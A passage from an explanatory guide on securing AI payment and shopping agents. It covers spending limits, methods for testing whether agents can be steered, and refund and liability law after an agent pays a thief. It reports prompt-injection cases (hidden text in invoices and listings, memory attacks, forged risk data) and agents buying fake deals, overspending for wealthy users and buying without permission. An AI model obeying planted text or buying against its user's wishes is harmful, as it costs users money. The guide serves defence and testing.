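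Louck notified the three developers on 6 July 2026. The paper had not been peer-reviewed when Antipov (2026) reported on it that month in *Ваш ИИ-агент может перевести деньги не туда*.

### What each limit stops

None of the three platforms restricted payments to a list of approved destinations by default. Louck mentions such a list as a further safeguard, and for most deployers it is the best place to start. The table includes it with the other main controls.

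| Control | What it stops | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approved payees | Payments to strangers, such as the $3 licence fee in Zscaler's study | An approved payee overcharges, or a thief gets onto the list |
| Cap per payment | A single large transfer | Many small payments |
| Cap per day and month | A long run of small payments | The agent loses up to the cap in every period |
| Delay before paying a new payee | A payment that someone spots in time | Nobody looks during the delay |
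| Separate low-balance account | Any loss above the balance, even if another limit fails | The account refills automatically |
| Human approval | A payment that the user recognises as wrong | She approves out of habit, or the fake payee looks genuine |

A payee list should identify payees by account rather than by name, because a thief can open an account under a familiar name. Each entry should also be as specific as the payment system allows. The fake documentation site took cards through Stripe, so a deployer who approved every business that uses Stripe would have approved the thief. Approving a marketplace may likewise amount to approving all its sellers, because, as Aviv and colleagues point out, the marketplace's name can hide the seller who set the price and supplied the goods.

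Delays suit payments that are large or hard to reverse. If the agent receives a message saying that the user's mother has changed banks, a 24-hour wait before the first payment to the new account gives the user time to phone her and check. Notice of the pending payment should reach the user by a route the agent doesn't control, such as a message from the bank. The same delay should apply to any increase in a limit. Otherwise, a thief who gets into the settings can raise the limit and empty the account within minutes.

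Giving the agent a separate account is the crudest control and perhaps the most dependable. If the agent can reach only £50, a flaw in the code that checks the caps can't cost more than £50. This requires turning off overdrafts and automatic top-ups and keeping the main account's login away from the agent. A separate account would also have limited the loss to the fake Sceptre site, because the attacker could have taken only what was in the connected wallet.

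### Two hundred payments of $3

Suppose a malicious page persuades an agent to pay $3, and the agent keeps returning to the page until it has tried to pay 200 times. A cap of $5 per payment allows all 200 payments, a total of $600. With a cap of $20 a day, the agent can make only six payments a day and lose $18, because a seventh would bring the day's total to $21.

For a budget B and identical payments of p, the most an attacker can take in one period is:

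loss = p × ⌊B / p⌋

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number of payments. If the agent keeps trying to pay until the $20 daily cap blocks it, every day for 30 days, and nobody notices, the losses reach $540, nearly as much as the $600 the cap was supposed to prevent. Adding a monthly cap of $50 stops the agent after 16 payments, at $48.

If a daily cap of $18 resets at midnight, the agent can spend $18 just before midnight and $18 just after, or $36 within a few minutes. A cap on spending over any 24-hour period prevents this. An organisation with 500 agents needs a shared cap as well, because 500 agents losing $18 each would cost it $9,000 in a day.

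Even a well-chosen cap fails if the software can approve two payments at once. Suppose $100 is left in the budget and two requests for $60 arrive together. If the software checks both before recording either, it approves both, for a total of $120. Louck measured this kind of error with a payment token meant to work only once. With two copies of the server running, the token worked twice in 30 percent of trials when the gap between checking and recording was a tenth of a millisecond, and in 57 percent when it was two milliseconds. The error never occurred with only one copy running.

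The remedy is to check the budget and deduct the payment in one indivisible step. Louck's gateway did this, and when it received three simultaneous requests for 60 units each against a budget of 100, it approved only one. A deployer can run the same test in an afternoon.

AP2 leaves part of this problem to the shopping agent, which must not reuse an open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous attempt. A compromised agent might ignore that rule, so the credential provider has to keep its own running total and reject anything over the budget.

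### When to ask the user

Asking the user before every payment is less safe than it looks, because people stop reading prompts that arrive too often. If the agent asks too rarely, though, it can make purchases the user would have refused.

Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, studied where people draw this line. They wrote 270 fashion and hotel purchase scenarios based on real reviews. Fifteen people each judged some or all of them from the shopper's point of view, choosing whether the agent should buy automatically, ask first or not buy. Sixteen models then made the same kind of decision, under instructions that the user had delegated the purchase and didn't want unnecessary interruptions.

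Even when the product suited the shopper, the evidence was complete, the price was normal and returns were allowed, people ruled out an automatic purchase in 37 of 63 judgements. They chose "buy automatically" 50 percent of the time for hotels, compared with 25 percent for fashion.

Depending on the model, the agents made the purchase in 39 to 87 percent of cases where a person had withheld permission. In 60 percent of the purchases made on weak evidence, the model had already marked the evidence as missing or conflicting.

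The models were much better at respecting a stated price limit. When an otherwise suitable product cost 20 percent more than the user's limit, they bought it in only 0.4 percent of cases. Stating a maximum in the request is therefore worthwhile. But nobody in this experiment was trying to deceive the agent, and the camera attack shows how a merchant can change the limit.

Shimizu and colleagues also tried using a separate, cheaper model to check, before each purchase, whether the product information answered the shopper's main concern. If it didn't, the model interrupted to ask the shopper. With the most permissive instructions, it interrupted 181 times, compared with 657 for a policy of always asking, and caught every purchase based on weak evidence. These purchases were fairly easy to catch because the researchers had deliberately removed or contradicted the evidence. A false claim on a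 seller's page would probably pass the check, because the model uses the seller's information.

A fixed rule won't suit everyone. Given 30 to 40 of a person's judgements, a simple statistical model predicted with a median accuracy of 79 percent whether that person would allow an automatic purchase. A model fitted to one person's fashion purchases didn't transfer to hotels. Participants agreed little with one another, but they were role-playing with no money at stake, so the study is better evidence that people differ than of what any one person would allow in practice.

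Learned preferences can reduce the number of prompts for ordinary purchases, but they shouldn't override the fixed limits. An error rate of about one in five in deciding whether to ask the user is tolerable for a pair of shoes but dangerously high for a new bank account.

The deployer can reserve approval prompts for the decisions that matter most: a new payee, changed bank details, a payment above the usual amount, a new subscription, and any request to raise a limit. Repeat purchases from approved payees can go through without a prompt and appear in a weekly list. If the user doesn't answer a prompt, the software should cancel the payment.

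The approval screen needs information from outside the agent, because a deceived agent will describe the payment as the attacker wants. The amount and the description of the goods should come from the merchant's signed checkout, and the payee from the bank's records or the deployer's list. The screen should also show whether the user has paid this account before and whether the payment will repeat. In Unit 42's gift-card scenario, the user approved the basket because she saw only the total, so the screen should list each item. The software must then make exactly the payment that the screen displayed. AP2's hash enforces this well, because any later change to the checkout invalidates the approval.

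### Enforcing limits outside the agent

To hold when the agent is deceived, a payment limit must be set in software that the agent can't change, such as the bank's systems, the card issuer's controls or a payment service that the deployer runs. Telling the model "never spend more than $20 a day" is useful but not enough, because the model may follow instructions on an attacker's page instead.

The agent should not have a card number or wallet key. If it does, an attacker can use a malicious page to make it type the number into a form, and the payment bypasses the deployer's checks. The payment service should hold the credentials, and the agent should send it a request containing a payee, an amount and a reason. Ordinary code checks the payee and the amount against the limits and ignores the reason, since an attacker can write a convincing one. The person who sets the limits should use a login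 that the agent doesn't have.

Grok's wallet lacked this separation, and Bankrbot apparently had no cap or payee list that would have blocked the transfer.

Card networks can add limits beyond the deployer's own systems. In AP2, the credential provider can send the payment mandate, which records what the user allowed, to the card network and get back a token that replaces the card number and works only within a set scope. That scope limits what a thief can do with a stolen token, so the mandate and token work best together. A deployer should ask the card issuer whether its tokens can be restricted to one merchant, one amount and a short period.

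The card issuer can also ask the cardholder to confirm a payment, as it does for many online purchases, but a deployer shouldn't rely on this check alone. In another attack by Aviv and colleagues, a fraudster with a stolen card runs the shopping agent and writes false risk information, including a claim that the cardholder has already confirmed. Credential providers and processors that trust this information skip the real confirmation. They should accept risk information only if a trusted source, such as the approval screen, has signed it.

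### Limits for the monthly transfer

Our user's payments to her mother are easy to limit because they hardly change. These settings assume that she has already chosen a service and that its fee is no more than £5:

| Setting | Value | Who sets or checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | The chosen transfer service | The payment service's approved list |
| Receiving account | Her mother's account number | The user types it in; the payment service compares it with every checkout |
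| Cap per payment and per month | £305 | The payment service and the card issuer |
| Frequency | Once a month, for 12 months | The payment service |
| Exchange rate | No more than 2 percent worse than a published reference rate | Ordinary code, using a source the transfer service doesn't control |
| Changed account number | A 24-hour delay and her approval | The payment service, which notifies her directly |
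| Balance available to the agent | £305 | The user, who tops it up herself each month |

The exchange-rate check is necessary because caps control only how much money leaves the account. A service could stay within £305 every month and still deliver far fewer pesos than a competitor.

With these settings, a thief who tricks the agent into entering another account number doesn't get paid, because the number doesn't match the one she typed. If the thief also tricks her into approving the change, she can lose up to £305, and her mother will probably notice that the money hasn't arrived. Before agreeing to a new account number, she should call her mother on a phone number she already has, not one from the message announcing the change.

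## Testing whether an agent can be steered

Payment limits cap what a deceived agent can lose, but they don't show how often someone could deceive it. To measure that, a deployer has to run the agent many times, with and without the manipulation, and compare its choices.

### A procedure for the test

The user's goal has to be precise enough to have a right answer. "Deliver the most pesos from £300, for cash pickup in Manila within two days" has one best answer among services with known prices. "Find me a cheap way to send money" is too vague, because a cheap service that takes a week may or may not suit the user.

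Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built tests like this in a mock online shop. In one test, the listings were identical except that one was slightly cheaper. GPT-4.1 still chose a more expensive one about 9 percent of the time, although nobody was trying to mislead it. A tester who ran only manipulated pages would have blamed such errors on the manipulation.

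A vague goal can lead an agent to choose badly even without an attacker. Market Business News describes an experiment by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University, not yet peer-reviewed, in which eight models chose between coffees and had to request each product detail separately. When the instructions clearly asked for the lowest price per weight, the models found it in 94 percent of sessions if requests were free and 83 percent if each request had a simulated cost of $10. With vaguer instructions, they found it in 89 percent of sessions if requests were free and 29 percent if they were not, and often did not look up the package weight at all. A tester should therefore log what the agent looked up as well as what it chose.

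With the goal fixed, the test goes like this:

1. Collect a set of offers. Before running anything, write down the best one and what each of the others would cost the user.
2. Make a clean version and a manipulated version that differ only in the manipulation. The product that the attacker wants to promote appears in both.
3. Shuffle the offers, and use the same shuffles for both versions.
4. Run both versions many times in fresh sessions, then repeat with other sets of offers.
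5. Record each choice, what the agent read, any doubt it expressed and any question it asked the user.
6. Calculate the attacker's gain and the user's loss.

The attacker's gain is the rise in the share of runs that end with the promoted product. The user's loss is the rise in the average cost of what the agent chose. In this invented example, service C is the one the attacker promotes:

| Service | Cost of sending £300 | Chosen, clean version | Chosen, manipulated version |
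|---|---|---|---|
| A | £4 | 80% | 40% |
| B | £6 | 10% | 10% |
| C | £11 | 10% | 50% |
| Average cost | | £4.90 | £7.70 |

The attacker gains 40 percentage points and the user loses £2.80 per transfer, or about £34 a year. If C also cost £4, the attacker would gain just as much but the user would lose nothing. A tester needs to score both the attacker's gain and the user's loss, as in SafeGEO, to distinguish effective advertising from harm.

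### The fake-deal experiment

On 14 and 15 November 2026, Slobodan Manic of the publication No Hacks had nine models shop for Christmas presents 6,156 times. Search Engine Journal published his account. Each of the six presents, which included a scented candle and an air fryer, had ten invented listings in the format that the e-commerce platform Shopify supplies to shopping agents. Eight listings had one distinguishing feature each, such as a higher rating, a lower price or an award. One contained an instruction to AI systems, hidden from people, to choose it. The last was a fake deal, with a perfect 5.0 rating from tens of thousands of reviews and a price between a fifth and a quarter of the others'.

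The agent could search the listings, ask the shopper a question or buy. Manic included the fake in 3,240 trips, and the models bought it in 1,202 of them, or 37 percent. The last column of the table gives the 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true rates that fits the result if the trips were independent.

| Model | Bought the fake | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 360 | 0% | 0–0.8% |
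| Gemini 4 Argon | 57 of 360 | 16% | 12–20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 80 of 360 | 22% | 18–27% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 140 of 360 | 39% | 34–44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 152 of 359 | 42% | 37–48% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 172 of 360 | 48% | 43–53% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 179 of 360 | 50% | 45–55% |
| Claude Sonnet | 206 of 360 | 57% | 52–62% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 216 of 360 | 60% | 55–65% |

The right answer is less obvious here than in a test with one cheapest product, because the fake would be the best buy if the numbers in its listing were true. The defensible response is to choose something else or to ask the shopper about the deal, but no model asked about a deal. In 315 trips a model wrote that a deal looked suspicious, and in 137 of those it bought the fake anyway. The models asked only ten questions in those trips, all about slipper sizes.

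A tester therefore shouldn't count an expressed doubt as a pass. A deployer could make the software pause a purchase whenever the model expresses suspicion, but on these counts that would have caught only 137 of the 1,202 fake purchases. Manic notes that some models don't show their reasoning, so his count may have missed some doubts.

The wording of the request strongly affected how often the models bought the fake. They bought it 19 percent of the time when the shopper stated no preference, 40 percent when the shopper asked for the very best and 53 percent when the shopper asked for the best value. They also bought it more often when it came first in the list (65 percent of trips) than when it came anywhere else (34 percent). Manic had shuffled the listings so that each came first equally often. If he had always put the fake first, his headline figure would have been close to 65 percent.

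The listing with the hidden note won only 14 of the 6,156 trips. Those 14 were about 2 percent of the trips with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and the listing never won with the other eight models. Every shelf included the note, so nobody can tell how often the listing would have won without it. The listing also competed against others with better ratings or prices. The result is good evidence that this note didn't work on these models, but weak evidence about a note that an attacker has refined, or one on a product that already looks attractive.

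In the 2,916 trips without the fake listing, the models made 2,915 purchases. They chose the listing with a 4.9-star rating in 78 percent of them and the one with a lower price in only 16 percent. The fake's perfect rating probably explains much of its effect, but it also had more reviews and a very low price, and the experiment can't separate the three. A tester could separate them by adding three versions of the fake, each with only one of these advantages.

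The shops were invented, and the agents had no way to look up who ran them. *ИИ-агенты покупают поддельные скидки в 37% случаев*, a Russian news report, notes that Manic reached the models through OpenRouter, which passes requests directly to them. The ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude apps may have extra checks. One independent author designed and ran the experiment, but he has published every request and answer so that others can check them. The experiment shows how readily these models trust a listing's numbers, but it doesn't estimate how often real shoppers lose money.

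### How much 360 trials can prove

Claude Opus 5.5 never bought the fake in 360 trips, but it still might. If its true rate of buying the fake is p, the chance of seeing no fake purchases in 360 trips is (1 − p)³⁶⁰. That chance falls to 5 percent when p is 0.83 percent, so at 95 percent confidence the true rate could still be as high as about 0.8 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately the same limit. To show that a rate is below 0.1 percent, a deployer would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

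When there are some failures, a common formula gives the interval:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For Gemini 4 Argon, p is 57/360, or 0.158, and n is 360. The part after the ± is 0.038, so the interval is roughly 12 to 20 percent. The formula needs results from repeated runs of each model, so nobody can apply it to Zscaler's payment test of 26 models.

These intervals are too narrow, because the trips weren't independent. Each model saw the same six shelves again and again. If Manic split the trips evenly, 60 of each model's 360 were for the same present, and a model that distrusts a $6 candle once will probably distrust it again. Statisticians adjust for this by calculating an effective number of trials:

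effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of trials per shelf and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 for no connection to 1 for identical results. With m at 60 and an assumed ρ of only 0.05, the 360 trials give about as much information as 91 independent ones. Argon's interval widens to about 8 to 23 percent, and the upper limit for Opus rises to about 3 percent. If ρ were 1, Opus's results would count as only six independent passes, and its true rate across all possible presents could be as high as 39 percent.

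This also affects comparisons between models. Argon's rate was 6 points below GPT-6.1 Sol's. That gap would just pass the usual test for a real difference if all the trips were independent, but it doesn't pass with 91 effective trials per model. Testing more products is therefore more useful than repeating the same ones. Buecheler and colleagues used six product pairs in each category and calculated their intervals by resampling whole pairs instead of single trials. They warn that even those intervals may be too narrow with so few pairs.

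### Runs with no attacker at all

An agent can also work against its user without any outside influence. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026), a study from Carnegie Mellon University and Cisco, reports 325,000 experiments on 13 models. The 32 invented users were all called Alex but differed in wealth, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. They made identical requests, and the agents chose from the same 200 flights, insurance plans or graduate programmes at fixed prices.

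Eight of the 13 models systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthier users, although nobody had told them to consider wealth. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gap, at $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance. Gemini 2.5 Flash did this even without a financial profile. After it read two emails from each user's inbox, the flights it recommended to wealthier users cost $175 more on average.

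This isn't always harmful, since richer travellers may prefer a more comfortable seat, but it is hard to defend when the user has asked for the cheapest flight. Given that request, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights that averaged $336 for wealthy users and $128 for the others. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the gap was about $20. Stating a maximum price as a number brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

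To measure how much a seller's manipulated page steers an agent, a tester should run the agent on clean and manipulated pages with the same user profile, because the profile alone can change how much the agent spends. For example, an agent with access to a wealthy user's inbox might read a manipulated page and book a flight that costs $230 more than the cheapest suitable one. If it overspends by $200 on clean pages with the same inbox, the seller's text accounts for only $30. The tester should repeat both versions with several profiles, and also run the agent with no personal information to measure the effect of the profile itself. When Priyanshu and colleagues made this comparison for flights, access to personal information raised the average recommended price by $85 for wealthy users and lowered it by $51 for low-income users.

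The users and their emails were artificial, and each user made a single request. A real inbox might contain weaker or more mixed signs of wealth.

### Position, badges and close rivals

The choice of competing products can change a test's result as much as the choice of manipulation. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) introduced ABxLab, software that intercepts web pages and alters them before an agent sees them. In over 80,000 trials, they showed pairs of products to 17 models, with each product in its own browser tab. Each pair appeared with no added text, with a one-line nudge on the first product, and with the same nudge on the second. One nudge was "This product is a best seller!" The most effective nudge claimed that the review site Wirecutter had made the product its top pick.

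When the two products kept their real ratings and prices, a nudge made GPT-5 choose a product 13 percentage points more often. When the researchers matched both ratings and prices, the same nudges had an effect of 53 points. For o3, the effect rose from 8 to 48 points. A seller's sentence has the most influence when the agent has few other reasons to prefer one product, so a test with one clearly superior product can make an agent look safer than it will be when the products are similar. A deployer should test both situations.

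Thirty people made the same choices with the real ratings and prices, and the nudges shifted their choices by about 10 points. The nudges shifted several models' choices by less than that, but shifted Claude Sonnet 4's by 37 points. All 17 models have since been superseded.

The position an agent favours depends on the model. In ABxLab's matched tests, most models preferred the product they viewed second, while GPT-4.1 Nano nearly always chose the first. Allouah and colleagues showed three models a page with two rows of four products. All three favoured the top row but preferred different columns. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to choose it. Position still affected the models' choices when the researchers told them to ignore it, or replaced the page with a plain text list. Because the direction of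 the effect varies, a tester has to shuffle the offers rather than apply a standard correction for first place.

### Expressing influence as a price

A choice rate can't rise above 100 percent, so it can't distinguish between strong influences. When the prices were equal, GPT-4o chose the headphones with the best-seller claim in all 144 trials. It also nearly always chose headphones whose description had one extra neutral sentence, so the claim and the neutral sentence appear about equally influential by this measure.

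In the price test by Buecheler and colleagues, the neutral sentence stopped working at a price premium of about 2 percent, and the best-seller claim at about 13 percent. Ranking influences by the premium they offset can give the opposite order from ranking them by how often the agent chooses the product at equal prices. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose a product with a low-stock warning 95 percent of the time and one with the positive wording about buyers keeping it 72 percent of the time, but the warning offset a far smaller premium than the positive wording did.

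The price equivalent is the premium at which the agent chooses the promoted product half the time. A tester can find it by drawing a straight line between the two results nearest to 50 percent. If an agent chooses the product in 60 percent of runs at a 12 percent premium and 40 percent at an 18 percent premium, the line crosses 50 percent at a 15 percent premium. On a £200 product, that makes the text worth £30 to the seller. If the products are otherwise equal, a user whose agent accepts that price loses £30.

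Allouah and colleagues estimated similar figures without searching for the crossing point. They varied prices and badges at random, then fitted a model in which b measures a badge's effect on the agent's choice and c measures the effect of price (on a logarithmic scale). The premium that the badge offsets is:

premium = exp(b / |c|) − 1

For Claude Sonnet 4 and the badge "Overall Pick", b was 1.060 and c was −1.623, which gives a premium of 92 percent. The premium was 65 percent for GPT-4.1 and 138 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" badge slightly reduced a product's chances on all three models. These premiums aren't directly comparable with the headphone results because they come from a fitted curve and because the shop, not the seller, awards the badge.

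A high price equivalent may only mean that the agent is insensitive to price. Amazon's small Nova Micro model kept choosing some promoted products at more than double the price. But when two products were identical and one cost 10 percent more, it chose the more expensive one about 44 percent of the time. Buecheler and colleagues therefore recommend a run in which only the price varies. The tester must also check each position separately, because an agent that always picks the first product will choose the promoted one exactly half the time and appear indifferent.

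The exact percentages are unstable. For the best-seller claim, they ranged from 10 percent to more than 26 percent across the six pairs of headphones. A deployer can use price equivalents to tell large influences from trivial ones, but shouldn't set a threshold that depends on a few percentage points.

### Attackers who keep trying

A test with one fixed text measures only how the agent responds to that text, and the memory attacks by Pulipaka and colleagues showed how much an attacker can gain by refining the text. A small mismatch between the text and the product can also make an agent look safe. With GPT-4o, the sentence "Recommended by audio experts" offset about 20 percent of the price of headphones but only 2 percent of the price of a coffee machine. When the sentence named experts in the right field, it offset about 22 percent of the coffee machine's price.

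The tester should therefore give a simulated attacker the same information a real one would have and a fixed number of attempts to improve the text. The tester should then try the best version on offers the attacker hasn't seen, because the top score from many attempts is partly due to luck. Buecheler and colleagues did this with nine sentences. In the new trials, the sentence that had scored highest before offset 13 percentage points more of the price than the average of the nine.

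An average over many products can hide an attack that works reliably on a few. Allouah and colleagues had a language model rewrite one seller's product description once, without inventing features. Across eight product categories, the seller's average gain was between 2.7 and 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model did the shopping. The rewrite made no clear difference in three-quarters of the combinations of category and model, but in the rest it produced gains of 9 to 24 points. The 24-point gain was for an iPhone cover, while the same approach failed for staplers.

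An average can also hide an effective attack text. If a tester tries 20 texts and one works every time while the others never work, the average success rate is 5 percent, but an attacker will use the one that works. A useful report gives the average and the result for the worst combination of text, product and model. The tester should rerun that worst case with new trials, since the highest of many noisy results tends to be an overestimate.

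Even an attack that usually fails can succeed through repetition. If a page has a 2 percent chance of steering the agent on each visit and the visits are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 visits is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. This hardly matters if the result is a slightly more expensive pair of slippers, but if the result is a payment to a thief, the deployer should base the decision on the chance of success over a year's use and the largest payment the agent's limits allow.

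### Testing again after an update

A deployer who switches models can't assume that earlier test results still apply, even if both models come from the same company. Allouah and colleagues found that when Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row of the page to the top row, and the products' shares of purchases changed substantially. In Search Engine Journal's *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify's Catalog*, Manic gave three Claude models identical lists of real products 50 times each. For coffee beans, Opus 5 chose a medium roast 48 times, while Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 favoured the dark roast with the most reviews.

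The deployer should repeat the test after any change to the model, the standing instructions, the tools or the search provider. Reusing saved copies of the offers lets the deployer compare the old and new results directly. Each repeat should also include a few new offers, in case someone has adjusted the agent to pass the test on the old ones.

Manic's experiment cost $69.97 in model fees, just over a cent per trip. Testing the money transfer with 30 sets of services, each in ten shuffles and two versions, would take 600 runs and cost about $7 at that rate. Testing an agent that reads full web pages would cost more, but the main burden is the time needed to prepare realistic offers and work out the best answer for each. Before starting, the deployer should write down which results would rule out using the agent, such as an average loss above £1 per transfer or a single payment to an unapproved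 account.

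## After a loss: records, refunds and liability

Limits and tests make losses smaller and less likely, but some agents will still pay the wrong person. How much the user gets back depends partly on her records and partly on laws that assume a human decides each payment.

### Stopping the payments and saving the evidence

The user should first cut off the agent's access to money at the bank, card issuer or wallet, because switching the agent off in its own settings may leave a saved card or scheduled payment working. She should also report the payment straight away, using the bank's official app or a phone number she has checked, as ConsumerAffairs' *Two banks warn AI shopping bots can be used by scammers* advises. Mondaq's *APP Fraud: Reimbursement And Legal Remedies* says a bank that hears early enough may be able to stop the transfer or recover the money before the thief moves it on.

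Acting quickly also affects a customer's legal rights. In the UK, *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* let a customer withdraw consent to a series of payments, after which any future payment in the series counts as unauthorised. Once she has reported the misuse of a card or login, she isn't liable for later unauthorised payments unless she acted fraudulently. She keeps her right to a refund only if she reports an unauthorised payment without undue delay, and within 13 months at most.

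The deployer should pause the agent without deleting its history, then copy these records to a place the agent can't write to:

| Record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| The user's instructions, limits and approvals | What she authorised |
| Tool calls, with their arguments and times | What the agent did and which account it paid |
| The full source of each page and email it read | Whether planted text changed the payment |
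| Memory entries and their origins | Whether the instruction came from an earlier session |
| Installed skills and tool descriptions, with versions | Who wrote the guidance the agent followed |
| Signed mandates and receipts | What the user approved and what the merchant sold |

Kiplinger recommends taking screenshots of all transactions and disputing the payment in writing. Screenshots don't capture text hidden from people, so the deployer also needs the page's code or the original email. The agent's own explanation can't replace these records, as Bankrbot's account of the May thefts showed.

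The written dispute should describe accurately what the user authorised and what the agent did, in terms the bank can check, such as "I told it to pay this supplier's saved account, and it paid a different one." Writing "I was hacked" is risky because it may be untrue, and the logs could later show that it is wrong.

Once copies are saved, the deployer can remove the planted text by quarantining the email, uninstalling the skill or deleting the false memory and its source. The same text may have reached other sessions, and searching every agent's logs for the thief's account number or web address will help find them. The deployer should replace any password or key that the affected agents could read. Before restoring access, the deployer should test the repaired agent in isolation by replaying the saved page to it.

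### The invoice and the rules on unauthorised payments

In RUSI's December 2026 example, a very small business's agent obeys hidden text in an invoice. If the invoice is for £900, the thief gets £900 and the business may still owe its real supplier the same amount. UK rules offer the owner two ways to get the money back from the bank, but a refund can be uncertain.

One set of rules covers unauthorised payments. A bank must refund such a payment by the end of the business day after learning of it. The customer may have to bear up to £35 of the loss if someone misused her card or login. She bears the whole loss if she acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent in protecting them.

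Under the regulations, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it or to a series that includes it. The owner knowingly gave her agent authority to settle invoices, so the bank can argue that she consented in advance. She can reply that she agreed to pay her suppliers, not a stranger. RUSI finds the rules unclear on whether a customer who sets up an agent permits it only to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details or gives it wider freedom to choose recipients.

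Under the regulations, consent has to take the form that the customer and the bank have agreed, so a restriction that exists only in the agent's instructions may not count against a bank that received a properly authenticated order. But if the customer denies authorising the payment, the bank has to prove that it authenticated and recorded the payment correctly, and a record that someone used the customer's login isn't necessarily enough to prove consent.

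Her position would probably be stronger if she had registered her restrictions with the bank. The regulations expressly allow her and the bank to agree spending limits, and an agreed list of supplier accounts would leave less room to argue about what she had consented to.

UK rules on strong customer authentication require two independent proofs of the payer's identity, such as a password and a fingerprint, and the payer must know the amount and the payee. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* suggests that a customer might complete this check once, when setting up the agent, or approve certain merchants in advance. Neither method would have shown the owner the thief's account number. If the law required a fresh check and the bank skipped it, she wouldn't be liable for an unauthorised payment, but she would still have to establish that it was unauthorised.

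### Reimbursement when the thief deceives software

The other route covers authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a thief tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. Mondaq's *APP Fraud: The Legal Reality* explains that the law treats such a payment as authorised despite the deception, so victims historically had few ways to recover their money. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse victims up to £85,000 within five working days. The scheme covers consumers, charities and microenterprises, so the business in the example would qualify.

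False invoices are a familiar form of this fraud. The owner would have had a good claim if she had read the invoice and paid it herself. But the rules describe a fraudster who manipulates, deceives or persuades "a consumer", and RUSI notes that the rules don't clarify what happens when the target is software.

A bank could therefore reject the owner's claim under the first regime by arguing that she authorised the payment, and under the second by arguing that nobody deceived her. She can answer that the thief deceived her through her agent, since she believed the agent was paying her supplier. Her argument fits the purpose of the scheme, but the wording doesn't settle whether it is correct.

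The Quincecare duty, named after a 1992 case, may not help her either. It requires a bank to make inquiries if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that a customer's agent is trying to defraud the customer. The Supreme Court held in 2023 that the duty doesn't apply when customers give the instruction themselves, according to Mondaq's *APP Fraud, Electronic Money Institutions, Derivative Claims And Quincecare*. It's doubtful that software counts as an agent in this legal sense. The software in the example also wasn't trying to defraud anyone, and a routine £900 invoice would hardly have looked suspicious to the bank.

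Our user with a mother in Manila might fall outside the reimbursement scheme because it covers only transfers through two UK payment systems, Faster Payments and CHAPS. If a thief changes the account number that her agent gives the transfer service, her UK payment still reaches the service as she intended, but the service then sends the money to the wrong account abroad. She would probably have to try to recover the money from the transfer service or the agent's provider instead.

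### The United States and the European Union

US rules leave a similar gap, according to the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a trade body for retail banks. Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. A customer who reports an unauthorised transfer within two days of discovering it is liable for at most $50. The limit rises to $500 if she reports it later but within 60 days, and after that there is no limit. The bank must prove that she authorised the transfer.

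However, a customer who gives her card or login to another person may be liable if that person exceeds their authority, until she tells the bank to stop accepting their transfers. Nobody has settled whether an AI agent counts as such a person. The rule has an exception for when someone obtains the card or login by fraud, but the invoice thief deceived software that already had access and never obtained either himself.

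Regulation Z limits a credit card customer's liability for unauthorised use to $50. The limit doesn't cover purchases by anyone with "actual, implied, or apparent authority" to use the card, which could include an AI agent.

Cards often protect buyers better than the law requires. The major networks promise cardholders zero liability for unauthorised transactions and have procedures for disputing charges when goods never arrive or turn out to be counterfeit. Someone whose agent bought shoes from a copycat shop could dispute the charge because the shoes never came, without first settling whether she had authorised the agent. The association warns that agents looking for lower fees may choose newer payment systems that lack these protections.

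Some US banks appear to be preparing customers to bear the loss. RUSI reports that in October JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, urged customers to understand the risks of a "liability transfer" when they use outside agents. Digital Royalty's *US Banks Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) claims that Citi, PNC and Citizens told customers in November that they were responsible for what an outside agent did in their accounts. Digital Royalty is a software company that sells AI development, so customers should check its claim against their bank's own terms.

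The UK regulations originally implemented the EU directive PSD2, so the EU's refund rules raise the same question about consent. In June 2026 the UK was still the only country that required reimbursement for APP fraud, according to Seers in *Britain's banks see fraud cases spike after refund rules take effect*. To get a refund, a business in the EU whose agent paid a false invoice would therefore rely mainly on showing that the payment was unauthorised.

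### The banks' warning and American Express's promise

The six banks that warned about shopping agents in September 2026 complained in their paper, *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*, of "unclear and inefficient allocation of liability" and of dispute procedures that leave out some of the companies involved. PYMNTS reported these complaints in *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026).

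InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026) reports that six banks propose that liability should follow the point where the risk or error enters the transaction, and that records should document the customer's identity, instructions and intent. The banks also propose that agents should disclose sponsored options, because a provider might favour products that pay it a higher commission. The principles are voluntary and have no timetable. The Paypers' *Six global banks publish agentic commerce principles* reports that the banks plan a further paper on how to apply them.

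The principle that whoever made the error should be liable sounds fair but would be hard to apply. In the invoice case, the error could have occurred when the supplier's email system let the thief in, when the agent obeyed the text, or when the bank accepted a new account without a check. The banks also have an interest in the principle, since customers usually ask them for the refund.

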